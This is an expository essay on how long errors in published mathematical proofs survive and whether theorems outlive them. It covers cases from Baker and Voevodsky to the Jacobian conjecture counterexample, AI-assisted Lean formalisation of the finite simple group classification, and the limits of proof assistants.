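In *On connected preimages of simply-connected domains under entire functions*, Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith (2018) reconstruct Baker's argument. Suppose there are two such regions, G and H, neither of which has holes, and a line runs from a point in G to a point in H. The function takes most values many times, so two separate curves can both map onto this line. A path that the function sends into G joins the curves at one end, and a path that it sends into H joins them at the other, forming a distorted rectangle. Baker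 concluded that the function must send the inside of the rectangle to an unbounded set. That is impossible, because the rectangle is bounded and the function is continuous.

The conclusion depends on the idea that two regions without holes, joined by a line, cannot enclose a bounded part of the plane in this way. In 2016 Julien Duval noticed that they can, because a region without holes can still bend like a horseshoe. If H bends around the line's starting point and crosses the line a second time, part of H and part of the line enclose a bounded area, and the function can send the rectangle there.

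Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith showed that an actual function can behave this way. For the function eᶻ + z, they constructed infinitely many separate regions without holes, where the set of points that the function sends into each region is connected. Baker's argument would rule out even two such regions. This invalidates his argument but doesn't disprove his theorem, because the regions need not be completely invariant. The theorem therefore became an open question again in 2018. Domínguez and Sienra tried to supply the missing case that year in *A complementary proof of Baker's theorem of completely invariant components*. But Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith object that this proof makes no essential use of what happens when the function is applied repeatedly, so it too would rule out their example.

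By then the flaw had spread, and Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith list six papers, including Baker's, whose proofs contain it. They found five later results that relied on the flawed theorems but can be proved by other arguments, and several more that they considered open again. Only one explicitly stated theorem, from a 2008 paper, turned out to be false, and no other paper had used it. They warn that the list may be incomplete, since mathematicians cite some of these papers heavily for results that are not in doubt.

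In 1992 and 1993 Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal for work in algebraic geometry, wrote a paper that became part of the foundation of a new theory, motivic cohomology. Voevodsky (2014) recalls in the lecture slides *Univalent Foundations* that several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars from 1993 onwards and used it in their work, but none of them noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. The error came to light in 1999 or 2000, when Voevodsky lectured on the material and Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be saved as stated, but a weaker and more complicated one was enough for all the applications. The corrected argument appeared in 2006.

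Voevodsky thought this happened because mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. His explanation fits this case, though the argument was also hard to check.

Some reused errors would have been easy to catch. Brent describes a formula that Vassilev-Missana published in a refereed journal in 2016. It relates the zeta function ζ(s), the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, to P(s), the same sum over primes only:

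2/ζ(s) = 2 − 2P(s) + P(s)² − P(2s)

At s = 2 the left side is about 1.2159 and the right side about 1.2230, so the formula is false. You can also see this without a calculator. Written out as a sum over whole numbers, the left side contains the term −2/30ˢ. The right side has no term for 30, because it involves products of at most two primes and 30 is 2 × 3 × 5. In 2021 Léo Agélas used the argument for this formula as the central part of a claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Brent found the error while trying to follow Agélas's preprint.

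### Counterexamples that people do not believe

People have to accept a counterexample before it can settle whether a theorem is true, and this can take a long time when the counterexample rests on an argument as difficult as the theorem's own proof.

In 1991 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in homotopy theory, which, roughly, treats two spaces as the same if they differ only by continuous deformation. They claimed that algebraic structures called strict ∞-groupoids can describe every space up to such deformation. Such a structure records points, paths between points, deformations of one path into another, deformations of those deformations, and so on. "Strict" means that the rules for combining these hold exactly, not just up to a further deformation.

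Carlos Simpson posted an objection in October 1998. In *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, Simpson argued that no strict structure of this kind can describe an ordinary sphere. The main idea takes two lines of algebra. Consider the deformations that start and end at the path that never leaves a given point. There are two ways to combine them, written here as ∗ and ·. Both have the same neutral element e, which changes nothing, and they obey an exchange rule:

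(a ∗ b) · (c ∗ d) = (a · c) ∗ (b · d)

Inserting e in suitable places gives:

a · b = (a ∗ e) · (e ∗ b) = (a · e) ∗ (e · b) = a ∗ b

a · b = (e ∗ a) · (b ∗ e) = (e · b) ∗ (a · e) = b ∗ a

In a strict structure, the two ways of combining are therefore the same, and the order never matters. On a sphere, changing the order takes a further deformation, which carries information about the sphere that a strict structure loses. Simpson wrote that mathematicians had in principle known about this problem for some time. His new version of the argument was general enough to cover Kapranov and Voevodsky's own construction.

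Simpson did not say where their proof went wrong. Formally, Simpson's paper shows that if two of their propositions are true, then one of their corollaries is false. *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* says that either their paper or Simpson's had to contain an error.

Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky stayed sure that they were right until the autumn of 2013. He later called the situation "outrageous" and explained that it was unclear which paper was wrong, since Simpson had not located a mistake, and that both he and Kapranov had strong reputations by 1998. Simpson's paper raised enough doubt that other researchers stopped using the theorem, but nobody challenged Kapranov and Voevodsky. *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) gave a second argument for Simpson's conclusion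 before Voevodsky changed his position.

The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky now carries a warning that the theorem is false and that the error is probably in the proof of Lemma 3.4. *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018) traces the failure to pasting diagrams, which show how higher-dimensional pieces fit together into one. Kapranov and Voevodsky had underestimated how complicated these diagrams can be. This explanation came 27 years after their paper and 20 years after the counterexample.

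Even when a journal accepts that a paper has errors, its correction may be inaccurate, and the errors can go on misleading readers. Frans and Kosolosky cite a complaint by Theodore Hill, who had found several counterexamples to claims in a 2006 article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. According to Hill, the journal's correction left out many of the flaws and introduced a new false claim, although he had sent the editors a counterexample to it. Later research articles and a book repeated the original errors. This is only one side of a dispute.

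### Problems that people think are solved

People are unlikely to look for a counterexample to something they believe is a theorem. The longest-lasting error here is of this kind, and concerns the 21st problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list.

The differential equation dy/dz = ay/z has the solution y = zᵃ. Following this solution once around the singular point z = 0 multiplies it by a fixed number. In a system of several equations, going once around a singular point multiplies the solutions by a matrix. Hilbert asked whether, for any choice of singular points and matrices, some system of a simple type called Fuchsian produces them. In a Fuchsian system, the coefficients grow no faster than 1/(z − p) near each singular point p.

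In 1908 Josip Plemelj published a proof that a Fuchsian system with chosen singular points can produce any given set of matrices. His construction gives a system that is Fuchsian at every singular point except possibly one, and the last step is meant to correct that point. This step works if at least one of the matrices is diagonalisable, meaning that a change of variables turns it into multiplication of each coordinate by a number, but it does not work in general. In 1989 Andrei Bolibrukh found matrices that no Fuchsian system with the chosen singular points can produce. Mathematicians had treated the problem as solved for most of the 81 years in between.

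The Jacobian conjecture has a more complicated history. It concerns maps that send each point (x, y) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x and y. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches areas near each point. The conjecture says that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, some polynomial map reverses the original one. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and subtracting x² from the second coordinate reverses it. The conjecture makes the same claim for any number of variables. A nonzero constant determinant guarantees that the map sends nearby points to different places, so the question is whether it could still send two distant points to the same place.

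The Jacobian conjecture dates from a 1939 paper by Ott-Heinrich Keller. According to web comments quoted in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Keller claimed a proof, Segre published three wrong ones, and Shafarevich offered another and treated the conjecture as established. Claude Chevalley reportedly mistook a wrong proof for a correct one in a review in the 1950s. These are informal recollections, and specialists may remember the period differently. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, describes the problem only as open since 1939.

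The same comments explain why the early proofs failed. In the 1960s Anatoli Vitushkin constructed a map that is not reversible although its determinant is never zero. The map was a counterexample to the reasoning in all the proofs known at the time, much as the regions of Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith were to Baker's. It was not a counterexample to the conjecture itself, because it was not polynomial. The function eᶻ is a simpler example in one variable. Its derivative is never zero, but it sends both 0 and 2πi to 1, so any proof that would apply equally well to eᶻ must be wrong.

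On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes it out. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). Arithmetic is enough to confirm this. At the second point, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first coordinate is therefore −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

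Readers could check Alpöge's map without trusting Alpöge's reputation or following a long argument, whereas readers of Simpson's paper had to do one or the other. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated the day after the announcement. Gao explains where such examples come from. The map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve, and since several tangent lines can pass through one point, several inputs can lead to one output.

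The counterexample disproves the conjecture for three or more variables, because one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. Nobody has an equivalent way to remove a variable, so the two-variable case does not follow. *Around the base ideal and the base locus of a Keller map* still described that case, whether every polynomial map of the plane with a constant, nonzero determinant is reversible, as open in November 2026. Any past proof that covered all numbers of variables therefore had a false conclusion, but those that covered only two variables may be wrong proofs of a true theorem.

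By 2026 specialists had regarded the conjecture as open for decades, so Alpöge's result did not overturn an accepted proof. Some mathematicians had earlier thought the conjecture was proved, until others found faults in the proofs.

### What happens when mathematicians check a proof

All these errors got past readers who were able to understand them. Few experiments have tested how well mathematicians check proofs. In the best-known one, reported in 2013, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when they saw an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

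The people who accepted the argument may have seen the disputed step and thought that an author could leave its justification to the reader, so the experiment does not measure how often mathematicians miss errors. But it is evidence that competent readers can reach different verdicts on the same short proof, and a journal often relies on the verdict of one referee.

Some readers do not try to judge whether a published proof is correct. Keith Weber interviewed mathematics professors at an American university about how they read papers, and Frans and Kosolosky quote some of the answers. One professor did not try to determine whether a published proof was correct: "If it is in a journal, I assume it is." Another said they did not read the proofs in journal papers. Other interviewees did pay attention to correctness, and the sample was too small to show how common either habit is.

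Readers who rely on journals in this way depend on referees who check selectively. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, whom Frans and Kosolosky also quote, believes that most papers in most refereed journals do not get a real check. He says the referee reads the introduction and the statements of the results, glances at the proofs, and recommends publication if everything seems fine. That is one mathematician's opinion, and the survey by Geist and colleagues, which found editors divided on how much referees should check, is weak evidence too. Only 11 of the 27 editors they wrote to replied, and editors who care about checking may have been more willing to answer.

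It would also be hard for referees to check everything, because authors leave out steps on purpose. Fallis argues that mathematicians sometimes accept a gap that the author never checked directly, and that a proof can even contain a gap that nobody in the field has worked through. He admits that an undisputed example of the second kind is hard to find. One reason may be that anyone trying to prove that such a gap existed would have to work through the missing steps.

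In 1972, Philip Davis described a related habit that he called splicing. An author cites a known theorem in the middle of a proof and leaves the reader to confirm that all its conditions hold. To check such a proof fully, a referee has to consult other papers, which contain splices of their own. William Thurston said that specialists also accept some results for which no written proof exists.

When somebody does insist on understanding every step, the results can be dramatic. Brent tells three such stories:

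- In 1888 Henri Poincaré entered a prize competition with a paper on the motion of three bodies under gravity. Charles Hermite, Gösta Mittag-Leffler and Karl Weierstrass, three of the leading mathematicians of the day, awarded it the prize. Edvard Phragmén, who was preparing the paper for printing, then asked Poincaré about passages that were hard to follow. In December 1889 Poincaré admitted an error that destroyed the claimed proof that the solar system is stable.
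- Hans Rademacher submitted a proof about the Riemann hypothesis in 1943. A journal accepted it and scheduled it for May 1945, but Carl Siegel found a flaw just in time for Rademacher to withdraw it.
- Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Nick Katz, who was refereeing it, found a gap that took Wiles and Richard Taylor more than a year to get around.

Phragmén wrote that only the author's standing made him hesitate to call the passage a great mistake. Voevodsky described the same deference more than a century later. Phragmén asked about the passage anyway, perhaps because he was preparing the text for print and had to deal with every page. All three papers were also about famous problems, and an ordinary lemma in an ordinary paper is much less likely to be checked this carefully.

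### How long errors last

Bernstein's list gives more dates. In 2017 Daniel Biss retracted a 2002 paper. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard described an error in the proof of a lemma that Norbert Roby published in 1976, and the lemma itself seems to be false. The table combines these cases with the ones above and two of the withdrawn papers from leading journals. It leaves out errors caught before publication, the disputed early history of the Jacobian conjecture, and security proofs, which have their own record of failure.

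| Proof | Published or in use | Error exposed | Years | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, four-colour theorem | 1879 | 1890 | 11 | Heawood found the false step |
| Tait, four-colour theorem | 1880 | 1891 | 11 | Flaw found in the proof |
| Plemelj, Hilbert's 21st problem | 1908 | 1989 | 81 | Bolibrukh found a counterexample |
| Dehn's lemma | 1910 | 1929 | 19 | Kneser found the gap |
| Roos, limits of sequences | 1961 | 2002 | 41 | Neeman found a counterexample |
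| Baker, invariant regions | 1970 | 2016 | 46 | Duval found the false step |
| Roby, Lemma 8 | 1976 | 2024 | 48 | Error found in the proof |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky, ∞-groupoids | 1991 | 1998 | 7 | Simpson found a counterexample |
| Voevodsky, motivic cohomology lemma | 1993 | 1999 or 2000 | about 7 | Voevodsky found the error while lecturing |
| Nakamura and Uhlmann | 1994 | 2003 | 9 | Authors withdrew the theorem |
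| Alesker | 1999 | 2007 | 8 | Author withdrew the theorem |
| Biss | 2002 | 2017 | 15 | Author retracted the paper |
| Vassilev-Missana, zeta formula | 2016 | 2021 | 5 | Brent found that the formula is false |

The dates involve some choices. For the last withdrawals, the table has to use the date of the notice, although someone may have known of the error earlier. Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem lasted 7 years if we count to Simpson's counterexample, and 22 if we count to the year Voevodsky accepted the counterexample.

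The wrong proofs in the table lasted about 24 years on average, with a median of 11. Neither number is an estimate of how long a wrong proof usually lasts, because the table includes only errors that somebody has found, which makes recent errors look short-lived. The three proofs from the 1960s and 1970s each lasted more than 40 years, while none of the six from 1991 or later lasted more than 15. If a proof from 1994 contains an error that will take 40 years to find, it isn't in the table yet, so this difference doesn't show that mathematicians now find errors faster.

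Suppose, for example, that ten wrong proofs appeared in 2000. Mathematicians found the errors in four after 5 years and in two more after 20 years, but had not found the other four by 2026. The six known errors lasted 10 years on average, but the average for all ten is already at least 16.4 years and will keep rising until somebody finds the rest.

Medical researchers have standard methods for estimating survival times when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Those methods require knowing which patients are in the study, so they can't be applied directly to errors in proofs, because nobody knows which papers from 2000 contain an error that hasn't been found yet.

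The table is not a random sample of known errors either. Authors who collect such cases prefer famous theorems and surprisingly long delays, which raises the average delay. They rarely write about an error that a colleague caught within a month. But specialists check famous theorems more closely than obscure ones, so errors in little-used papers may last longer than any in the table. A new search can also reveal many old errors at once. In October 2026, according to Bernstein's list, the company Axiom Math published counterexamples to more than 30 claims in the literature on the classification of finite simple groups.

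## When a proof is wrong, is the theorem usually still true?

Most published theorems are probably true, including many with wrong proofs, but an error in the proof is still a good reason to doubt the theorem. Mathematicians often make a stronger claim than the evidence supports, which is that published proofs contain many mistakes but the theorems are nearly always true. Of the 28 papers in which George Bergman reported an error, 11 had an incorrect result, so all the results were correct in at most 61% of them.

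### Where the claim comes from

Gwern Branwen writes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that "although the proofs are usually wrong, the results are usually right". Branwen calls the evidence entirely anecdotal, and its best-known parts are recollections.

According to the mathematician Richard Hamming, Ralph Boas, who edited Mathematical Reviews, found that most of the new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. This is a second-hand report of an impression, and even if it is accurate, we can infer little from it about how often a theorem with a wrong proof is true. Suppose that 50 out of 100 proofs are wrong. If 90 of the theorems are true, the 10 false ones must all have wrong proofs, so 40 of the 50 theorems with wrong proofs (80%) are true. If only 60 of the theorems are true, which is still "most", the 40 false ones must all have wrong proofs, so only 10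 of the 50 (20%) are true.

According to the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, the publishers of David Hilbert's collected papers found them full of errors and hired Olga Taussky-Todd, who spent three years correcting them. Rota said she could correct everything without major changes to the theorems, except for one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen later showed that the standard axioms can neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis. Rota's story is also an anecdote, and Hilbert was not a typical author.

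Rota also recalled showing a colleague a draft of his own in which every statement had something wrong with it. The colleague corrected them all, and the paper appeared with the changed statements.

Early calculus is better evidence, because anyone can compare the old results with the modern ones. Its inventors reasoned with infinitely small quantities, which they sometimes treated as zero and sometimes did not. Later mathematicians replaced this reasoning with consistent definitions and recovered the main results, occasionally with extra conditions. But people had used these results the most, and had therefore tested them the most.

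### A 15,000-page test

The classification of finite simple groups allows a much larger test. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing one member of the group after another always gives a member, and each member has an inverse in the group that undoes it. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes.

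The classification theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it had a large gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with another 1,221 pages.

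In October 2026 Axiom completed a version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. Dozens of AI agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. The theorem is true, so no finite simple group is missing from the list.

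But the published proof was wrong in places, and the counterexamples to more than 30 claims in Bernstein's list came from this project. The most serious problem was in an argument that John Walter had published 40 years earlier.

### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

Walter's argument was meant to prove the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps mathematicians identify an unknown simple group from a smaller group inside it. Walter Feit and John Thompson had proved in 1963 that a finite simple group has an even number of elements unless all its elements commute, meaning that applying any two of them in either order gives the same result. A group with an even number of elements must contain an involution, an element that undoes itself. Following a strategy that Richard Brauer had promoted in 1954, mathematicians then studied the involution's centraliser, which consists of all the elements that commute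 with it.

A normal subgroup is a smaller group that one can factor out of a larger one. The centraliser can cause difficulty if it has a normal subgroup with an odd number of elements that does not come from one in the whole group. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, defines a group as unbalanced if, for some involution, the largest odd-sized normal subgroup of the centraliser does not lie inside the largest odd-sized normal subgroup of the whole group.

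For example, the rearrangements of seven objects that need an even number of swaps form a simple group, the alternating group of degree 7. One of its involutions swaps object 1 with 2 and object 3 with 4. The three rotations of objects 5, 6 and 7, including the one that moves nothing, commute with this involution and form a normal subgroup of its centraliser. But a simple group's only normal subgroups are itself and the trivial one, which contains only the transformation that changes nothing. The three rotations therefore do not come from an odd-sized normal subgroup of the whole group, so the group is unbalanced.

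The theorem, which Gilman and Solomon (1979) stated as a conjecture in *Finite groups with small unbalancing 2-components*, limits where this can happen. An unbalanced group must contain a component built around a simple group from a short list, which consists of alternating groups of odd degree, certain matrix groups over number systems of odd size, and two individual groups. The example above fits because 7 is odd. Mathematicians can therefore deal with the listed groups separately and assume in all other cases that the unwanted part of the centraliser is absent.

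*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (机器之心, 2026) gives the fullest account of Walter's mistake. Walter worked with a restricted family of simple groups, and a key step assumed that a certain operation on them would produce only simple groups in the same family. The agents found a counterexample, the group PSL₂(49).

This group consists of two-by-two matrices with entries from a number system of 49 elements. Raising every entry to the seventh power is a symmetry of the group, and it is an involution because doing it twice gives x⁴⁹, which equals x for all 49 elements. The entries it leaves unchanged are those with x⁷ = x, and they form a smaller number system of 7 elements. Matrices with these entries give the simple group PSL₂(7), which therefore appears in the involution's centraliser. But Walter's family excludes PSL₂(7). According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), this is because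 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime that is one less than a power of 2.

Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had both worked on the original classification. The agents got round the problem by using a theory that Solomon had developed in 1976 to prove a new result, "Preservation of simple tops", which establishes that under certain conditions the relevant simple group structure survives when one compares particular subgroups. This makes it possible to trace the structure directly from one subgroup to another, without Walter's assumption that the family is closed under the operation. Combined with known results, the new result proves the Unbalanced Group Theorem in the form required for the classification. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter proof that uses only methods from the original period and does not rely on the new result.

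That shorter route suggests that Walter's theorem never depended on his mistake in any deep way. Mathematicians also had another source for the theorem in the second-generation proof, a later reworking of the classification. 虎嗅网 reports that Axiom could have borrowed from that proof, but that this would have added a great many dependencies.

### How serious the errors were

The agents recorded several hundred problems, according to 虎嗅网. Axiom says most are minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing hypotheses, but counts 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record. Самойлова (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики* that some of the 34 are statements with counterexamples, so the 34 probably overlap with Bernstein's "more than 30".

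One false lemma was in the work by Aschbacher and Smith that filled the gap in 2004. The lemma equates two quantities, but for the group SL₂(5) one is 1 and the other is 2. Replacing the equality with an inequality makes the lemma true, but a later argument had used the equality, so the team also had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

| Severity | Example | Repair | Number |
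|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Misprint, error in a table, missing hypothesis | Correct the text | Most of several hundred |
| False lemma | Aschbacher and Smith's equality | Weaken the lemma and extend another argument | Some of the 34 |
| Failed proof of a major theorem | Walter's argument | Find a new route | The most substantial of the 34 |
| False final theorem | None | None needed | 0 |

Thirty-four serious problems in 15,000 pages is about one per 440 pages. The true rate could be higher, because an agent that finds its own proof of a lemma can miss a mistake in the published one. But hardly any body of work in mathematics has had more expert attention.

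The final classification theorem and the Unbalanced Group Theorem were still true, but more than 30 smaller claims were false as stated. These errors would not have affected anyone who used only the classification, but applying one of the false claims elsewhere could have led to a false result.

Specialists had changed theorem statements in this literature before. Thompson (1974), in *Nonsolvable finite groups all of whose local subgroups are solvable, VI*, admitted having missed a simple group in earlier work and added it to the list in the main theorem. Strictly speaking, the original theorem was false, since the missing group is a counterexample. The omission matters because the theorem is meant to give a complete list, though most mathematicians would probably say it was right apart from that one group. The second-generation proof has needed corrections too. In their errata, Capdeboscq,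 Gorenstein and colleagues thank 18 people by name for finding errors.

### Theorems that did not survive

The Italian school of algebraic geometry has a more mixed record. From about 1885 to 1935, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and others studied curves and surfaces given by polynomial equations, and they often relied on geometric intuition where later mathematicians wanted a proof. Enriques's classification of surfaces, one of their main achievements, held up when Kunihiko Kodaira and others proved it again with modern methods.

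Some of Severi's theorems were false. In 1946 he claimed that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. Wolf Barth constructed a degree-six surface with 65 nodes in 1996. In 1934 Severi had claimed that finitely many parameters are enough to describe the collections of points on a surface, up to a standard notion of equivalence. David Mumford showed in 1968 that this is false for a large class of surfaces.

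When a proof fails, often nobody knows whether the theorem is true. Bernstein quotes the withdrawal notices for three theorems published in leading journals. Semyon Alesker wrote of his 1999 theorem in *Annals of Mathematics*, "We do not know if Theorem A is true". Gen Nakamura and Gunther Uhlmann said they had been unable to prove the general result they had published in *Inventiones Mathematicae*. Daniel Biss and Benson Farb asked readers to treat their claim, published in the same journal, as an open problem.

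Biss and Farb's theorem, that no finite set of elements generates a certain group of symmetries of a surface, turned out to be false. In 2009 its proof was known to be wrong, but no counterexample was known. In 2017 Mikhail Ershov and Sue He proved that a finite set is enough if the surface has at least 12 holes. In this case, the lack of a known counterexample was a poor guide to whether the theorem was true.

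A theorem published in 2010 by Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio went 14 years without a valid proof but turned out to be true. It concerns entanglement, a connection between quantum systems that ordinary physics cannot reproduce. It describes how quickly the chance of mistaking an entangled state for an unentangled one falls as an experimenter measures more copies. In 2022 Brandão, Plenio and five colleagues reported an error in the proof and wrote that it called into question "a number of established results in the literature". In 2024 Masahito Hayashi and Hayata Yamasaki proved the theorem by another method. Ludovico Lami, who had helped to report the error, separately did the same that year.

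Of the 13 long-lived errors from Kempe's in 1879 to Vassilev-Missana's in 2016, only three were in proofs of theorems now known to be true as stated, and two of those three were proofs of the four-colour theorem. At least four of the theorems were false. This sample understates how often the theorem is still true, because false theorems are easier to expose and so are over-represented among known errors.

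Bergman's reviews have less of this bias, because Bergman read each paper looking for mistakes of any kind. But 61% is only an upper limit on the share of papers whose results were all true. The share whose main theorems were true may be higher, since some of the 11 incorrect results may be minor.

### Why theorems outlive their proofs

Mathematicians usually have evidence for a theorem before they have a proof, because they work out small cases, look for counterexamples and compare the statement with similar theorems. That evidence remains when the proof fails, so there is still reason to expect the theorem to be true.

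Mathematicians are also good at choosing what to prove. Branwen observes that they try to prove true statements far more often than false ones, but isn't sure why. One possibility Branwen suggests is that they do a lot of checking unconsciously and can write down only part of it. Rota repeated a saying that the mathematician Solomon Lefschetz never gave a completely correct proof or made a wrong guess. That shouldn't be taken literally, but it describes a real skill. If nine out of ten of a mathematician's guesses are right, most of the theorems they prove incorrectly may well still be true.

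Theorems also support one another. Scott Viteri and Simon DeDeo modelled this in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2022), starting from a puzzle about long proofs. If each step of a 500-step proof has an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is under 1%. Yet mathematicians are confident in much longer proofs.

Viteri and DeDeo represent a proof as a network that links each claim to the claims it helps to prove. In their model, a reader becomes more confident in a claim if its premises or its consequences seem right, so a weak step can gain support from the claims around it. They applied the model to 48 proofs written for the proof assistant Coq and five they mapped by hand, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. At realistic error rates, confidence in the whole network could jump suddenly from doubt to near certainty.

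This explains how a mathematician can reasonably believe a theorem without being sure of every line, but it does not show that the belief is true. The support is also much weaker if the claims could all fail for the same reason. Suppose a reader thinks a lemma is as likely to be true as false, and then checks five of its consequences. Each would certainly hold if the lemma were true, and would have a 50% chance of holding if it were false. If the five checks are independent and all succeed, the lemma is about 97% likely to be true. If all five consequences depend on the same hidden assumption, so that they hold or fail together, they count as one check, and the probability is only 67%. Many mathematicians used Jan-Erik Roos's theorem for 41 years before Amnon Neeman found a counterexample, so heavy use was not much of a test in that case.

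### When the protection is missing

A new subject has few worked examples and few neighbouring theorems that a false claim could contradict. Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov's false theorem about ∞-groupoids concerned structures that were hard to calculate with, and the few people who could judge it had few known cases to check it against. Even if Boas's impression was right about the established fields whose papers he read, it may be a poor guide to a subject that is only ten years old.

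The Jacobian conjecture attracted several wrong proofs, and it is false in three or more dimensions. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains why trial and error was unlikely to turn up a counterexample. The known one uses three polynomials of degree seven in three variables. In general, three such polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust (120 each), while 1,329 coefficients of the Jacobian determinant have to vanish. A mathematician could have tried a huge number of examples, seen the conjecture hold every time, and become confident that it was true.

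Claims that a list is complete have a similar weakness, because checking the known examples cannot reveal an unknown one. Émile Mathieu discovered the first five of the 26 sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s, and nobody found another until Zvonimir Janko did in 1965. A mathematician who claimed in 1960 that there were only five could have pointed to almost a century without a counterexample.

The protection is also weaker when people want a particular conclusion. Branwen quotes a commenter who estimates that three to five false proofs of the Jacobian conjecture appear on arXiv every year. Specialists do not accept these proofs, but they show how often the wish to settle a famous problem leads people to believe an argument that fails. Outside pure mathematics, an engineer who has designed a system looks for a proof that it is safe, whether or not there was already good evidence that it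 is. If the proof turns out to be wrong, there may be little other reason to believe the conclusion.

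## How far does checking by computer remove the risk?

A proof assistant almost eliminates invalid steps in a proof. Readers missed the error in Kempe's colour swaps for 11 years and the one in Baker's distorted rectangle for 46, but Lean's kernel would have rejected both. However, the kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so it will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Most of the remaining risk is therefore in statements and definitions, which people still have to read.

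### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-written formalisation of the proof in Lean. The AI produced 13 million lines in 11 days, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took people about 20 years of work in total.

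Formalisation starts with the statement. Here is an attempt, close to one that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

```
def Fermat : Prop := ∀ n x y z : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Suppose an author states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that for all natural numbers n, x, y and z, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ is different from zⁿ. The statement compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The author has to add that x, y and z are positive. A mistake like this is usually found because nobody can finish a proof of a false statement.

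A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built one on purpose from Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A simplified version looks like this:

```
def Goldbach : Prop := ∀ n : ℕ, 6 ≤ n → Even n →
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p + q) - n = 0
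```

Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the last condition for every even n from 6 upwards, and the proof takes one line. Most readers would take the condition to mean that p + q equals n. Karazoupis's version correctly passed six kernel checks, because the proof is valid and only that interpretation is wrong. The experiment doesn't measure how often people make such mistakes by accident.

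A statement also depends on the definitions it uses. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem takes only whole numbers, addition and powers, which are in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Hales counts more than 100,000 definitions and over 700 contributors in Mathlib, so someone would probably have noticed an error in its definition of addition by now. A theorem about newer or rarer objects needs new definitions, which few people have tried out. If one is wrong, every statement that uses it means something other than what was intended.

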